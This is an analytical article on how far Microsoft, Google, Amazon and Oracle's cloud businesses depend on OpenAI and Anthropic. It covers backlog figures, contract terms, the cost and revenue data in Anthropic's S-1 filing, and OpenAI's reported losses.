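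Investors can no longer make the same calculation for Intelligent Cloud from the quarterly results. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports two new segments. "Agents and Infra", which combines Azure with office subscriptions, took in $76.8 billion, up 25%. "Devices and Consumer" took in $15.5 billion, down 3%. The office subscriptions, which defenders of AI spending would have called non-AI, now share a segment with the data centres that OpenAI rents. Microsoft still publishes growth rates for Azure and the office subscriptions, but the new segment totals don't show how much profit each one earns.

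### Estimates for Google Cloud and AWS

Neither Alphabet nor Amazon publishes its revenue from AI labs. The bank UBS made the most specific estimate for Google, putting the labs' share of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026 at 27%. MZ calculated from this that the labs accounted for 40% to 53% of Google Cloud's growth over the previous year.

The same calculation for the September quarter gives a similar range. Google Cloud's revenue rose from about $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion, and 27% of $30.7 billion is $8.3 billion. If the labs had supplied 15% of revenue a year earlier, or $2.3 billion, they would account for 39% of the growth. If they had supplied nothing, they would account for just over half, but that assumption is as unlikely here as it is in the 69% claim about Microsoft.

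The UBS figure is an outside analyst's estimate that MZ took from press coverage. It covers the whole year, though the labs' share probably changed from month to month. If the true share were 20%, the labs would have supplied 25% to 40% of the September quarter's growth under the same two assumptions. Even so, Google Cloud probably depends on the labs for its growth about as much as Intelligent Cloud does, and possibly more.

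MZ considered its estimate for AWS the least certain of the three. It built the estimate from Anthropic's estimated spending on computing and a guess at how Anthropic divides that spending between suppliers. MZ thinks lab revenue has hardly begun to affect AWS's growth, because most of the labs' commitments fall due years from now.

Anthropic's expected spending on servers is some evidence against that view. *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* (Parekh, 2026) quotes reporting by The Information that Anthropic expected to spend upwards of $20 billion on renting servers in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, which is an increase of roughly $13 billion. In the September quarter, AWS was adding revenue at a rate of about $52 billion a year. If AWS received half of Anthropic's increase, Anthropic would account for about an eighth of AWS's growth, and if AWS received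 all of it, about a quarter.

Those figures are probably too low, because Anthropic made its forecast in mid-December 2025, before its revenue jumped, and the calculation leaves out OpenAI, which also rents from AWS. Judging by these figures, the labs already seem to matter to AWS, but it isn't clear how much.

Cloud companies also earn revenue by selling access to the labs' models. When a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through AWS or Google Cloud, for example, the cloud company keeps part of what the bank pays. The Information reported that Anthropic expected cloud companies to keep nearly $2 billion from such sales in 2026 and $6 billion in 2027. This revenue would fall if Anthropic's models fell behind, but it comes from customers who use AI rather than from a lab's investors.

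### How companies measure backlog

Revenue shows how much the labs have bought so far, and backlog gives some idea of what they have promised to buy. Backlog is the part of signed contracts that the cloud provider has not yet earned, whether or not it has sent a bill. *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue* (Sean, 2026) separates a cloud commitment, which is a promise to buy services later, from deferred revenue, which the provider has already billed or collected. Microsoft and Amazon call deferred revenue "unearned revenue".

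Suppose a customer agrees to spend $100 million on cloud services over five years and pays $10 million in advance. The cloud company's backlog rises by $100 million, of which $10 million is unearned revenue. If the customer uses $15 million of services in the first year, the company records that amount as revenue and the backlog falls to $85 million.

Backlog can understate future sales because it leaves out unsigned renewals and services that customers buy without a commitment. It can also grow when a company changes what it counts. In early 2026 Alphabet began including contracts with an original term of a year or less, and it has not disclosed how much of the later increase came from the change.

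| Company | Backlog, September 2025 | Backlog, September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (commercial customers) | $392 billion | $677 billion | 73% |
| AWS | $200 billion | $578 billion | 189% |
| Google Cloud | $155 billion | $561 billion | 262% |
| **Total** | **$747 billion** | **$1,816 billion** | **143%** |

S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) provides the earlier figures, and Huxiu provides the later ones. Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial contracts, including those for office software as well as cloud services. Oracle's backlog rose from $455 billion in August 2025 to $523 billion by the end of November.

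### The labs' share of backlog

In spring 2026, The Information estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the combined $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Reports on each company's contracts add up to roughly the same amount.

| Company | Backlog | Commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $625 billion | $281 billion, OpenAI only | 45% |
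| AWS, March 2026, plus a deal signed in April | $464 billion | About $232 billion | About 50% |
| Google, March 2026 | $460 billion | About $200 billion, Anthropic only | 43% |
| Oracle, November 2025 | $523 billion | About $300 billion, OpenAI only | 57% |
| **Total** | **$2,072 billion** | **About $1,013 billion** | **49%** |

The quality of the evidence varies. Microsoft's 45% comes from a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished in February 2026. Google's $200 billion comes from one anonymous person with knowledge of the deal. Oracle's figure is OpenAI's commitment of $60 billion a year, which S&P Global mentions, multiplied by the five-year contract length given in news reports. For AWS, new commitments of $100 billion from each lab come to 43% of the total, and earlier contracts make up the rest of The Information's estimate.

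The shares have also changed since then. If Anthropic's commitment to Google was still about $200 billion in September, it would have been 36% of the larger backlog. According to Huxiu, Amazon's chief executive told analysts in October that each lab had added more than $100 billion of long-term purchases. AWS's backlog grew by only $82 billion in the September quarter, so he cannot have meant that both additions entered the backlog that quarter.

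The labs account for even more of the recent growth in backlog. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose by $233 billion in the last three months of 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft counted the whole commitment, the rest of its backlog shrank by about $17 billion. At AWS, OpenAI accounted for $100 billion of the $120 billion increase in the first quarter of 2026.

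But customers other than OpenAI still accounted for about half of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025, or about $344 billion. A year earlier, its entire backlog, including any commitments from OpenAI, was $298 billion. The non-OpenAI backlog therefore grew by at least 15% over the year, and by more if OpenAI accounted for part of the earlier total.

### When the revenue is due

A $100 billion contract over ten years may bring in far less than $10 billion in its first year. MZ, who signed large Azure contracts at Microsoft, describes how this happens. The customer lists projects it expects to move to the cloud, many of them years away, and signs for the largest total its board will approve, because a larger total earns a larger discount. Its usage then starts small and grows as it completes the projects.

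Amazon publishes the average remaining life of its long-term contracts, weighted by their value. It rose from 4.0 years in June 2025 to 6.4 years in June 2026, while the backlog rose from $195 billion to $496 billion. MZ used these figures to estimate the average life of the contracts that Amazon had added:

- June 2025: $195 billion × 4.0 years = 780
- June 2026: $496 billion × 6.4 years = 3,174
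- increase: 3,174 − 780 = 2,394
- average life of the added $301 billion: 2,394 ÷ 301 = 7.95 years

The calculation assumes the old contracts did not change over the year, although customers had used up part of them and the rest had moved closer to expiry. MZ adjusted for this and got 7.85 years. The result was still about 7.0 years when half of the old backlog was assumed to be gone. The new contracts clearly run much longer than the old ones.

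MZ then treated the eight years as the average wait before AWS earns the money. A ten-year contract that a customer uses evenly has an average wait of five years, so an average of eight would mean most of the revenue comes near the end. By MZ's calculation, use would have to grow about 61% a year, so a $100 billion contract would bring in about $0.5 billion in the first year and $38 billion in the tenth.

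That conclusion is much less secure, because a contract's remaining life could mean the time until it ends. If the labs' $200 billion of new commitments had ten years left and the other $101 billion had four, the average would be 8.0 years, almost exactly MZ's figure, even if each customer's usage stayed level from year to year. First-year spending of $0.5 billion would also be strangely low for Anthropic, which expected to spend more than $20 billion on servers in 2026. MZ warns against treating the 61% as a forecast of Anthropic's spending.

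Microsoft's disclosures are better evidence that the labs' commitments fall due late, because Microsoft publishes the share of its backlog it expects to turn into revenue within 12 months. That share fell from 40% to 25% in the quarter when Microsoft added OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to the backlog.

- September 2025: 40% of $392 billion = $157 billion
- December 2025: 25% of $625 billion = $156 billion
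- September 2026: 30% of $677 billion = $203 billion

Microsoft's backlog grew by $233 billion in late 2025, but the amount due within a year did not grow. Over the year to September 2026, the total backlog rose 73% and the amount due within 12 months rose 29%, a figure also reported in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The 29% rate is close to the 30% growth in Microsoft Cloud revenue that quarter and is a better guide to the coming year.

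Oracle expected to deliver 10% of its $523 billion backlog within 12 months and another 30% over the following two years. That leaves about $314 billion for later, slightly more than OpenAI's whole contract.

Google's backlog is due sooner. Alphabet expected to earn just over half of its $519.5 billion backlog within two years of June 2026, or about $130 billion a year. Google Cloud's revenue was then running at $99 billion a year. Existing contracts alone would therefore keep Google Cloud growing for a while, if customers pay and Google builds the capacity in time.

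### Cash paid in advance

Advance payments would make the labs' commitments safer for the cloud companies, but there is little evidence of such payments. Amazon's unearned revenue was $24.9 billion in June 2026, almost unchanged from six months earlier, while AWS's backlog had doubled from $244 billion to $496 billion. Unearned revenue also includes Prime memberships, but even if all of it were for AWS, customers would have paid in advance for only 5% of the backlog.

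Microsoft's commercial backlog grew 84% in fiscal 2026. Its unearned revenue, which is money customers pay in advance, grew more slowly. It rose 6.6% to $14.9 billion in Intelligent Cloud and 14.6% to $57.9 billion in the office segment, where many customers pay for a year at a time. MZ concludes that Microsoft has $45 of commitments for every dollar of cash. That ratio is too high because it compares the backlog of the whole commercial business with the advance payments of one segment. With company-wide figures for both, the ratio is about nine to one ($684 billion ÷ $75.7 billion).

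Cloud customers usually pay for what they use after they have used it, so the absence of prepayment does not mean the contracts are fake. But it does put risk on the cloud company, which has to buy land, chips and power before a lab pays for them. If the lab later cannot pay, the company has already spent the money and has to find another customer.

### "Potential renegotiation of commitments"

Microsoft added a warning to its quarterly report for December 2025 that estimating its backlog can involve significant judgement about "variable consideration and potential renegotiation of commitments". Variable consideration is any part of the price that is not fixed in advance, for instance because of credits or discounts that depend on use. Microsoft repeated the wording in its annual report for fiscal 2026.

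MZ found no such language in earlier filings and takes its appearance as a sign that the backlog is less firm than the headline number suggests. The timing gives this reading some support, because the wording appeared in the same quarter as the new OpenAI agreement. Amazon also changed its wording in 2026 to allow for revenue that arrives after a contract's original term, and Alphabet added contract duration to the factors it lists as affecting timing.

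Microsoft may have mentioned renegotiation simply out of careful accounting, because when a single contract makes up more than a third of the backlog, a change in its terms has a much larger effect on the total. Microsoft did not name a customer or report that anyone had asked for new terms. The wording shows that Microsoft considers renegotiation possible enough to mention, but not that it expects one.

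Renegotiation is still a realistic possibility. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025 and modified it in spring 2026. MZ adds that a cloud company can usually bill a customer that uses less than it promised, but the two sides tend to settle the shortfall in their next contract because neither wants to damage the relationship.

A change in contract terms could lower annual revenue without reducing backlog. Suppose a lab has promised to pay $100 billion over eight years, or $12.5 billion a year on average, and persuades its supplier to spread the same amount over twelve. The backlog is still $100 billion, but average annual revenue falls by a third, to $8.3 billion. The supplier's servers may also wear out before the last payments arrive.

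### Future dependence and ability to pay

Backlog is good evidence that the cloud companies will depend more on the labs if current plans work out. Anthropic's $200 billion commitment to Google runs for five years from 2027 and averages $40 billion a year, about a third of Google Cloud's revenue at its September 2026 pace. OpenAI's $60 billion a year would exceed Oracle's entire fiscal 2025 revenue of about $57 billion. Google would still have search if it lost its largest cloud customer, but Oracle has no business of comparable size.

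If an AI lab failed, only part of the backlog would turn into losses. Much of it is for data centres that do not exist yet, and a cloud company that loses a contract before building avoids most of the cost. The company could also rent finished sites to other customers while computing power remains scarce. Losses would be largest if a lab failed after the data centres were built and while demand was weak everywhere. A lab's failure and weak demand are likely to coincide, because investors would probably lose confidence in several AI companies at once.

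US revenue rules offer some protection against counting money that customers will never pay, because a company may treat an agreement as a contract only if it considers payment probable. But the company makes that judgement when it signs, and has to revisit it only if circumstances change significantly. If a lab plans to pay in 2031 out of revenue it does not yet have, the company can only forecast whether it will pay.

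Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said of OpenAI in the Bloomberg article, "They actually have to do well to pay the bill." When he raised the matter with Microsoft's finance chief, she pointed him to the 55% of the backlog that came from other customers. Oracle said publicly that it was highly confident OpenAI could raise the money and meet its commitments, but that statement did not cover whether OpenAI could earn the money from its own customers.

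The forecasts behind the commitments assumed that the two labs' revenue in 2029 would be 20 to 30 times what it was in 2025, according to The Information. OpenAI expected to spend about $180 billion on servers in 2029, four times its plan for 2026. If its revenue grew only tenfold by then, OpenAI would probably have to raise more money, buy less or ask for new terms. Its suppliers' backlog might not change until it did one of these things.

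## What the AI labs' own filings add

A hyperscaler's cloud segment records what a lab paid, but not where the lab got the money. The lab's own accounts report its sales, its computing bill and the money it raised, so they can show whether sales covered the bill.

Neither of the two main labs had published such accounts until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Before doing so in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC that contains its financial statements and describes its main contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on October 26. A week later the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results. The shares began trading on November 19.

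### Anthropic's sales and its computing bill

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, the cost was 55% of revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amendment's third-quarter figures and their growth since the second quarter, so readers can estimate the earlier quarters.

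| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure cost | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 (estimate) | $4.8 billion | $3.4 billion | 71% |
| April–June 2026 (estimate) | $11.5 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| **First half of 2026** | **$16.3 billion** | **$9.0 billion** | **55%** |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

In early 2025, then, Anthropic's computing bill was about $200 for every $100 of sales. Even if it had no other expenses, sales would have covered only half of that bill, so at least half had to come from investors or lenders. Amazon and Google were among those investors, so some of the cloud revenue they earned from Anthropic may well have been money they had invested in it. The accounts don't prove this, because other investors had also put in money.

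In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales were 1.8 times its computing costs, which left $7.3 billion for everything else. By then, it could have paid its computing suppliers from sales alone, without investors' money. Zinner reports that Anthropic credits the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. If sales slowed and grew less quickly than that cost, the ratio would fall.

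This test is generous, because it lets computing take the first claim on sales. A stricter version assumes that Anthropic uses sales to pay all its other expenses first. It still passes in the second quarter, when the company made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third it made an operating loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links to expensive capacity that Anthropic hired at short notice. The stricter test then gives:

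- total operating costs: $16.96 billion + $0.57 billion = $17.53 billion
- costs other than computing: $17.53 billion − $9.86 billion = $7.67 billion
- sales left for computing: $16.96 billion − $7.67 billion = $9.29 billion
- shortfall: $9.86 billion − $9.29 billion = $0.57 billion, or 6% of the computing bill

So between none and 6% of that quarter's computing bill depended on outside money. The corresponding range for early 2025 starts at 50%.

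These are accounting costs, and cash can move at other times, but the cash figures agree. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. That must leave out new funding, since Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May alone. The post also explains that Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for a period in which it took in more cash than it spent because it had to revalue its convertible notes as its shares rose in value. The same rise gave Amazon a gain on its investment, and no cash moved in either case.

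### How much of the investors' money Anthropic has used

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, net, since it was founded. That is less than the $18 billion Amazon alone had invested by June 2026. Because Anthropic still had most of the money that hyperscalers and other investors put in, that money has not come back to the hyperscalers as revenue, though it may later.

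The share sale in November added far more. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven companies: the chip firms AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes all seven as companies that Anthropic buys from. Suppliers provided 22% of the new money. Their $26.0 billion would pay for about eight months of computing at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic still receives circular financing but no longer needs it to pay its current bills.

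Anthropic probably could not have signed such large computing contracts without a large cash balance to reassure its suppliers, and it may need one for future contracts. Comparing sales with costs doesn't capture this dependence.

Zinner describes conditions on some of the suppliers' remaining funding. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, at Anthropic's request, until December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if revenue misses the target. Google's purchase of shares alongside the public offering reduces the total. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

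Under Google's condition, Anthropic can get the money most easily when its sales are strong and it needs the money least. In a slump, Google could hold back funding just as Anthropic was losing customers. Amazon's condition is closer to the circular financing that critics describe, because the investment arrives as Anthropic takes on more of Amazon's capacity. But the two amounts total at most 15% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with the two companies.

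Broadcom's arrangement is the closest to the loans that Lucent made in the telecom boom. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also finances the rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the notes can total $42 billion and carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of financed rent would become about $1.5 billion of debt after five years. An analyst who looks only at Anthropic's cash would miss this debt, because the financed rent doesn't reduce the cash balance.

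### What Anthropic must pay the hyperscalers

Anthropic also disclosed the minimum it must spend with three hyperscalers, regardless of how much capacity it uses. The table compares these minimums, as Sean reports them, with each hyperscaler's backlog at the end of September 2026.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Share of supplier's backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 22% |
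| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 19% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 7% |
| **Total** | **$276.2 billion** | | **About $34 billion** | **15%** |

The shares for Google and Amazon are slightly too high because Anthropic had already spent part of those minimums by September, and the backlog no longer includes the amount spent.

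If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal for which Microsoft has not delivered the capacity.

That makes these contracts firmer than the ordinary cloud commitments MZ described, where the two sides tend to settle any shortfall in their next deal. Sean calls them some of the most bankable revenue the cloud companies have. But as Zinner points out, the cloud companies can collect only what their customers are able to pay.

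The three minimums are less than a third of Anthropic's total payment commitments. A further amendment on November 10 put that total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of it is for computing and supporting infrastructure.

| When due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
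| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments due over the next twelve months would exceed it. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue once they reach $117 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, about three times its recent pace. A lab that passes the test today could therefore fail it within a year even if it kept all its customers.

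Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sale brought the total to roughly $250 billion before fees and later spending. That would cover the first year's payments three and a half times. The hyperscalers can be fairly confident of payment for the next year or two, but if Anthropic's revenue falls short of expectations, a growing part of what they receive will again come from investors.

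Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will earn. EconoTimes reports that he described planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning growth that the company expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This is a sensible precaution if the forecasts are good, but outsiders cannot check them.

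### Why the filing and the press give different totals

Press reports had put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion, much more than the $121.3 billion minimum. For Microsoft, the minimum is now $44.9 billion, more than the $30 billion of Azure purchases the companies announced in November 2025. The Amazon figures are close. Inter Capital (2026) cites an announced commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years, and the filing lists $110.0 billion.

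The Google figures may cover different things, since the reported $200 billion was for five years from 2027, while the minimum runs for a little over seven years from April 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity based on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, price and other conditions. Google is only one of the companies supplying this extra capacity, but if it received a little over half of the estimated amount, the two agreements together would come to about $200 billion. Zinner found nothing in the filing that shows whether the press figure covers both.

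Contracts also change. The Google minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later.

A headline figure may also be an upper limit. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, over terms that run into 2029. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, the nine months from October 2026 to June 2027 would cost at most $28 billion, so less than a quarter of the headline amount is firm.

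Anthropic's costs also help check estimates of cloud revenue. The UBS estimate that AI labs supply 27% of Google Cloud's revenue implies about $8.3 billion for the September quarter. Anthropic's entire computing bill that quarter was $9.9 billion, and its original contract with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month, according to Inter Capital. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the quarter, it had about $6.1 billion left for Google, Amazon and all other suppliers. The UBS estimate could still be right if other labs paid Google at least $2.2 billion, plus an amount equal to whatever Anthropic paid Amazon and the other suppliers. It could also be right if Google sold Anthropic chips, which a buyer would record as an asset and not as an immediate cost. Otherwise, the estimate looks too high for that quarter.

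### Sales through cloud companies

EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces run by the companies that supply Anthropic's computing accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Those first-half sales came to about $7.8 billion.

Anthropic reports sales through cloud companies gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue. If a bank pays $100 to use Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net reporting, it would record $80 of revenue. Profit would be the same, but $50 of computing costs would be 50% of revenue under gross reporting and 63% under net reporting.

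The method therefore changes how sales compare with computing costs, but not by enough to reverse the result for early 2026. If cloud companies kept 20% of their marketplace sales, Anthropic's net revenue would have been $14.7 billion, and computing would have cost 61% of that. Even with all marketplace sales excluded, the remaining $8.5 billion would have covered about 95% of the computing bill.

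A lab and a hyperscaler can also offset what they owe each other without transferring cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to take repayment by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

### Whose money the customers spend

Some of Anthropic's customers are also its suppliers and shareholders, so they have their own ties to the AI boom. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or to put into their products. These purchases may still be worth the price. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

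Start-ups are harder to assess because some may pay for Claude with venture capital, as they do for search advertisements, and charge their own users less than Claude costs them. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private companies, estimates that businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Those businesses include banks and manufacturers as well as start-ups that would disappear if investors stopped funding them.

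Nobody has published the share of Anthropic's revenue at risk, meaning the share that comes from direct purchases by hyperscalers and start-ups. In the third quarter, Anthropic could have lost 42% of its sales and still covered its computing costs. Those purchases would therefore have to exceed 42% of revenue to overturn the conclusion that its other customers could pay for the computing. Anthropic had no such margin on its total costs, because it was already making a small operating loss.

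Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed computing bills with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. A business that uses Claude through a cloud marketplace can often switch to a rival's model on the same service. If Anthropic had lost 25% of its third-quarter revenue while its computing bill stayed the same, computing would have been 78% of revenue instead of 58%.

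### OpenAI still depends on outside money

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from press reports of what it told investors. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay but still does not measure cash spent.

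Adding the loss to revenue gives adjusted costs of $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for each dollar of sales. In the second quarter the figure was $2.51, so OpenAI's revenue now covers a larger share of its costs. But the loss still grew, because costs rose by $4.1 billion between the two quarters and revenue by only $3.3 billion.

Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the same three months, as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers. OpenAI also had to pay its staff and its other cloud suppliers. How much of Microsoft's $10 billion came from investors or lenders depends on which bills OpenAI's sales paid:

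- If sales paid Microsoft first, none of it did.
- If sales paid the same share of every bill, $5.2 billion did.
- If sales paid everyone else first, all of it did.

The same calculation for Anthropic's whole computing bill gave a range of 0% to 6%. OpenAI's figures do not establish where Microsoft's revenue came from, but they show that OpenAI could not have paid all its bills from sales. OpenAI is therefore a customer that can keep paying only while it receives new money. Anthropic was too in early 2025, when computing alone cost about twice its revenue, but its sales grew so fast that this was no longer true within a year. OpenAI could do the same, though Anthropic's success is weak evidence that it will.

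OpenAI's revenue is not directly comparable with the $17.0 billion Anthropic reported for the quarter. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some people took this as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had suggested. Axios (2026) reported that the figures differed because the higher one had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis, the two labs had similar annual revenue, roughly $70 billion at OpenAI and $68 billion at Anthropic.

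If the same 40% increase applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been $14 billion and its adjusted costs $24.9 billion, or $1.78 per dollar of sales instead of $2.09. The loss would still have been $10.9 billion, so losses are easier to compare than sales when two labs count revenue differently.

OpenAI filed for its own public offering on June 8, 2026, according to PitchBook, but had not published a registration statement by early December. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company has put off any listing until 2027. SEC rules let a company submit draft registration statements confidentially, but it must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).
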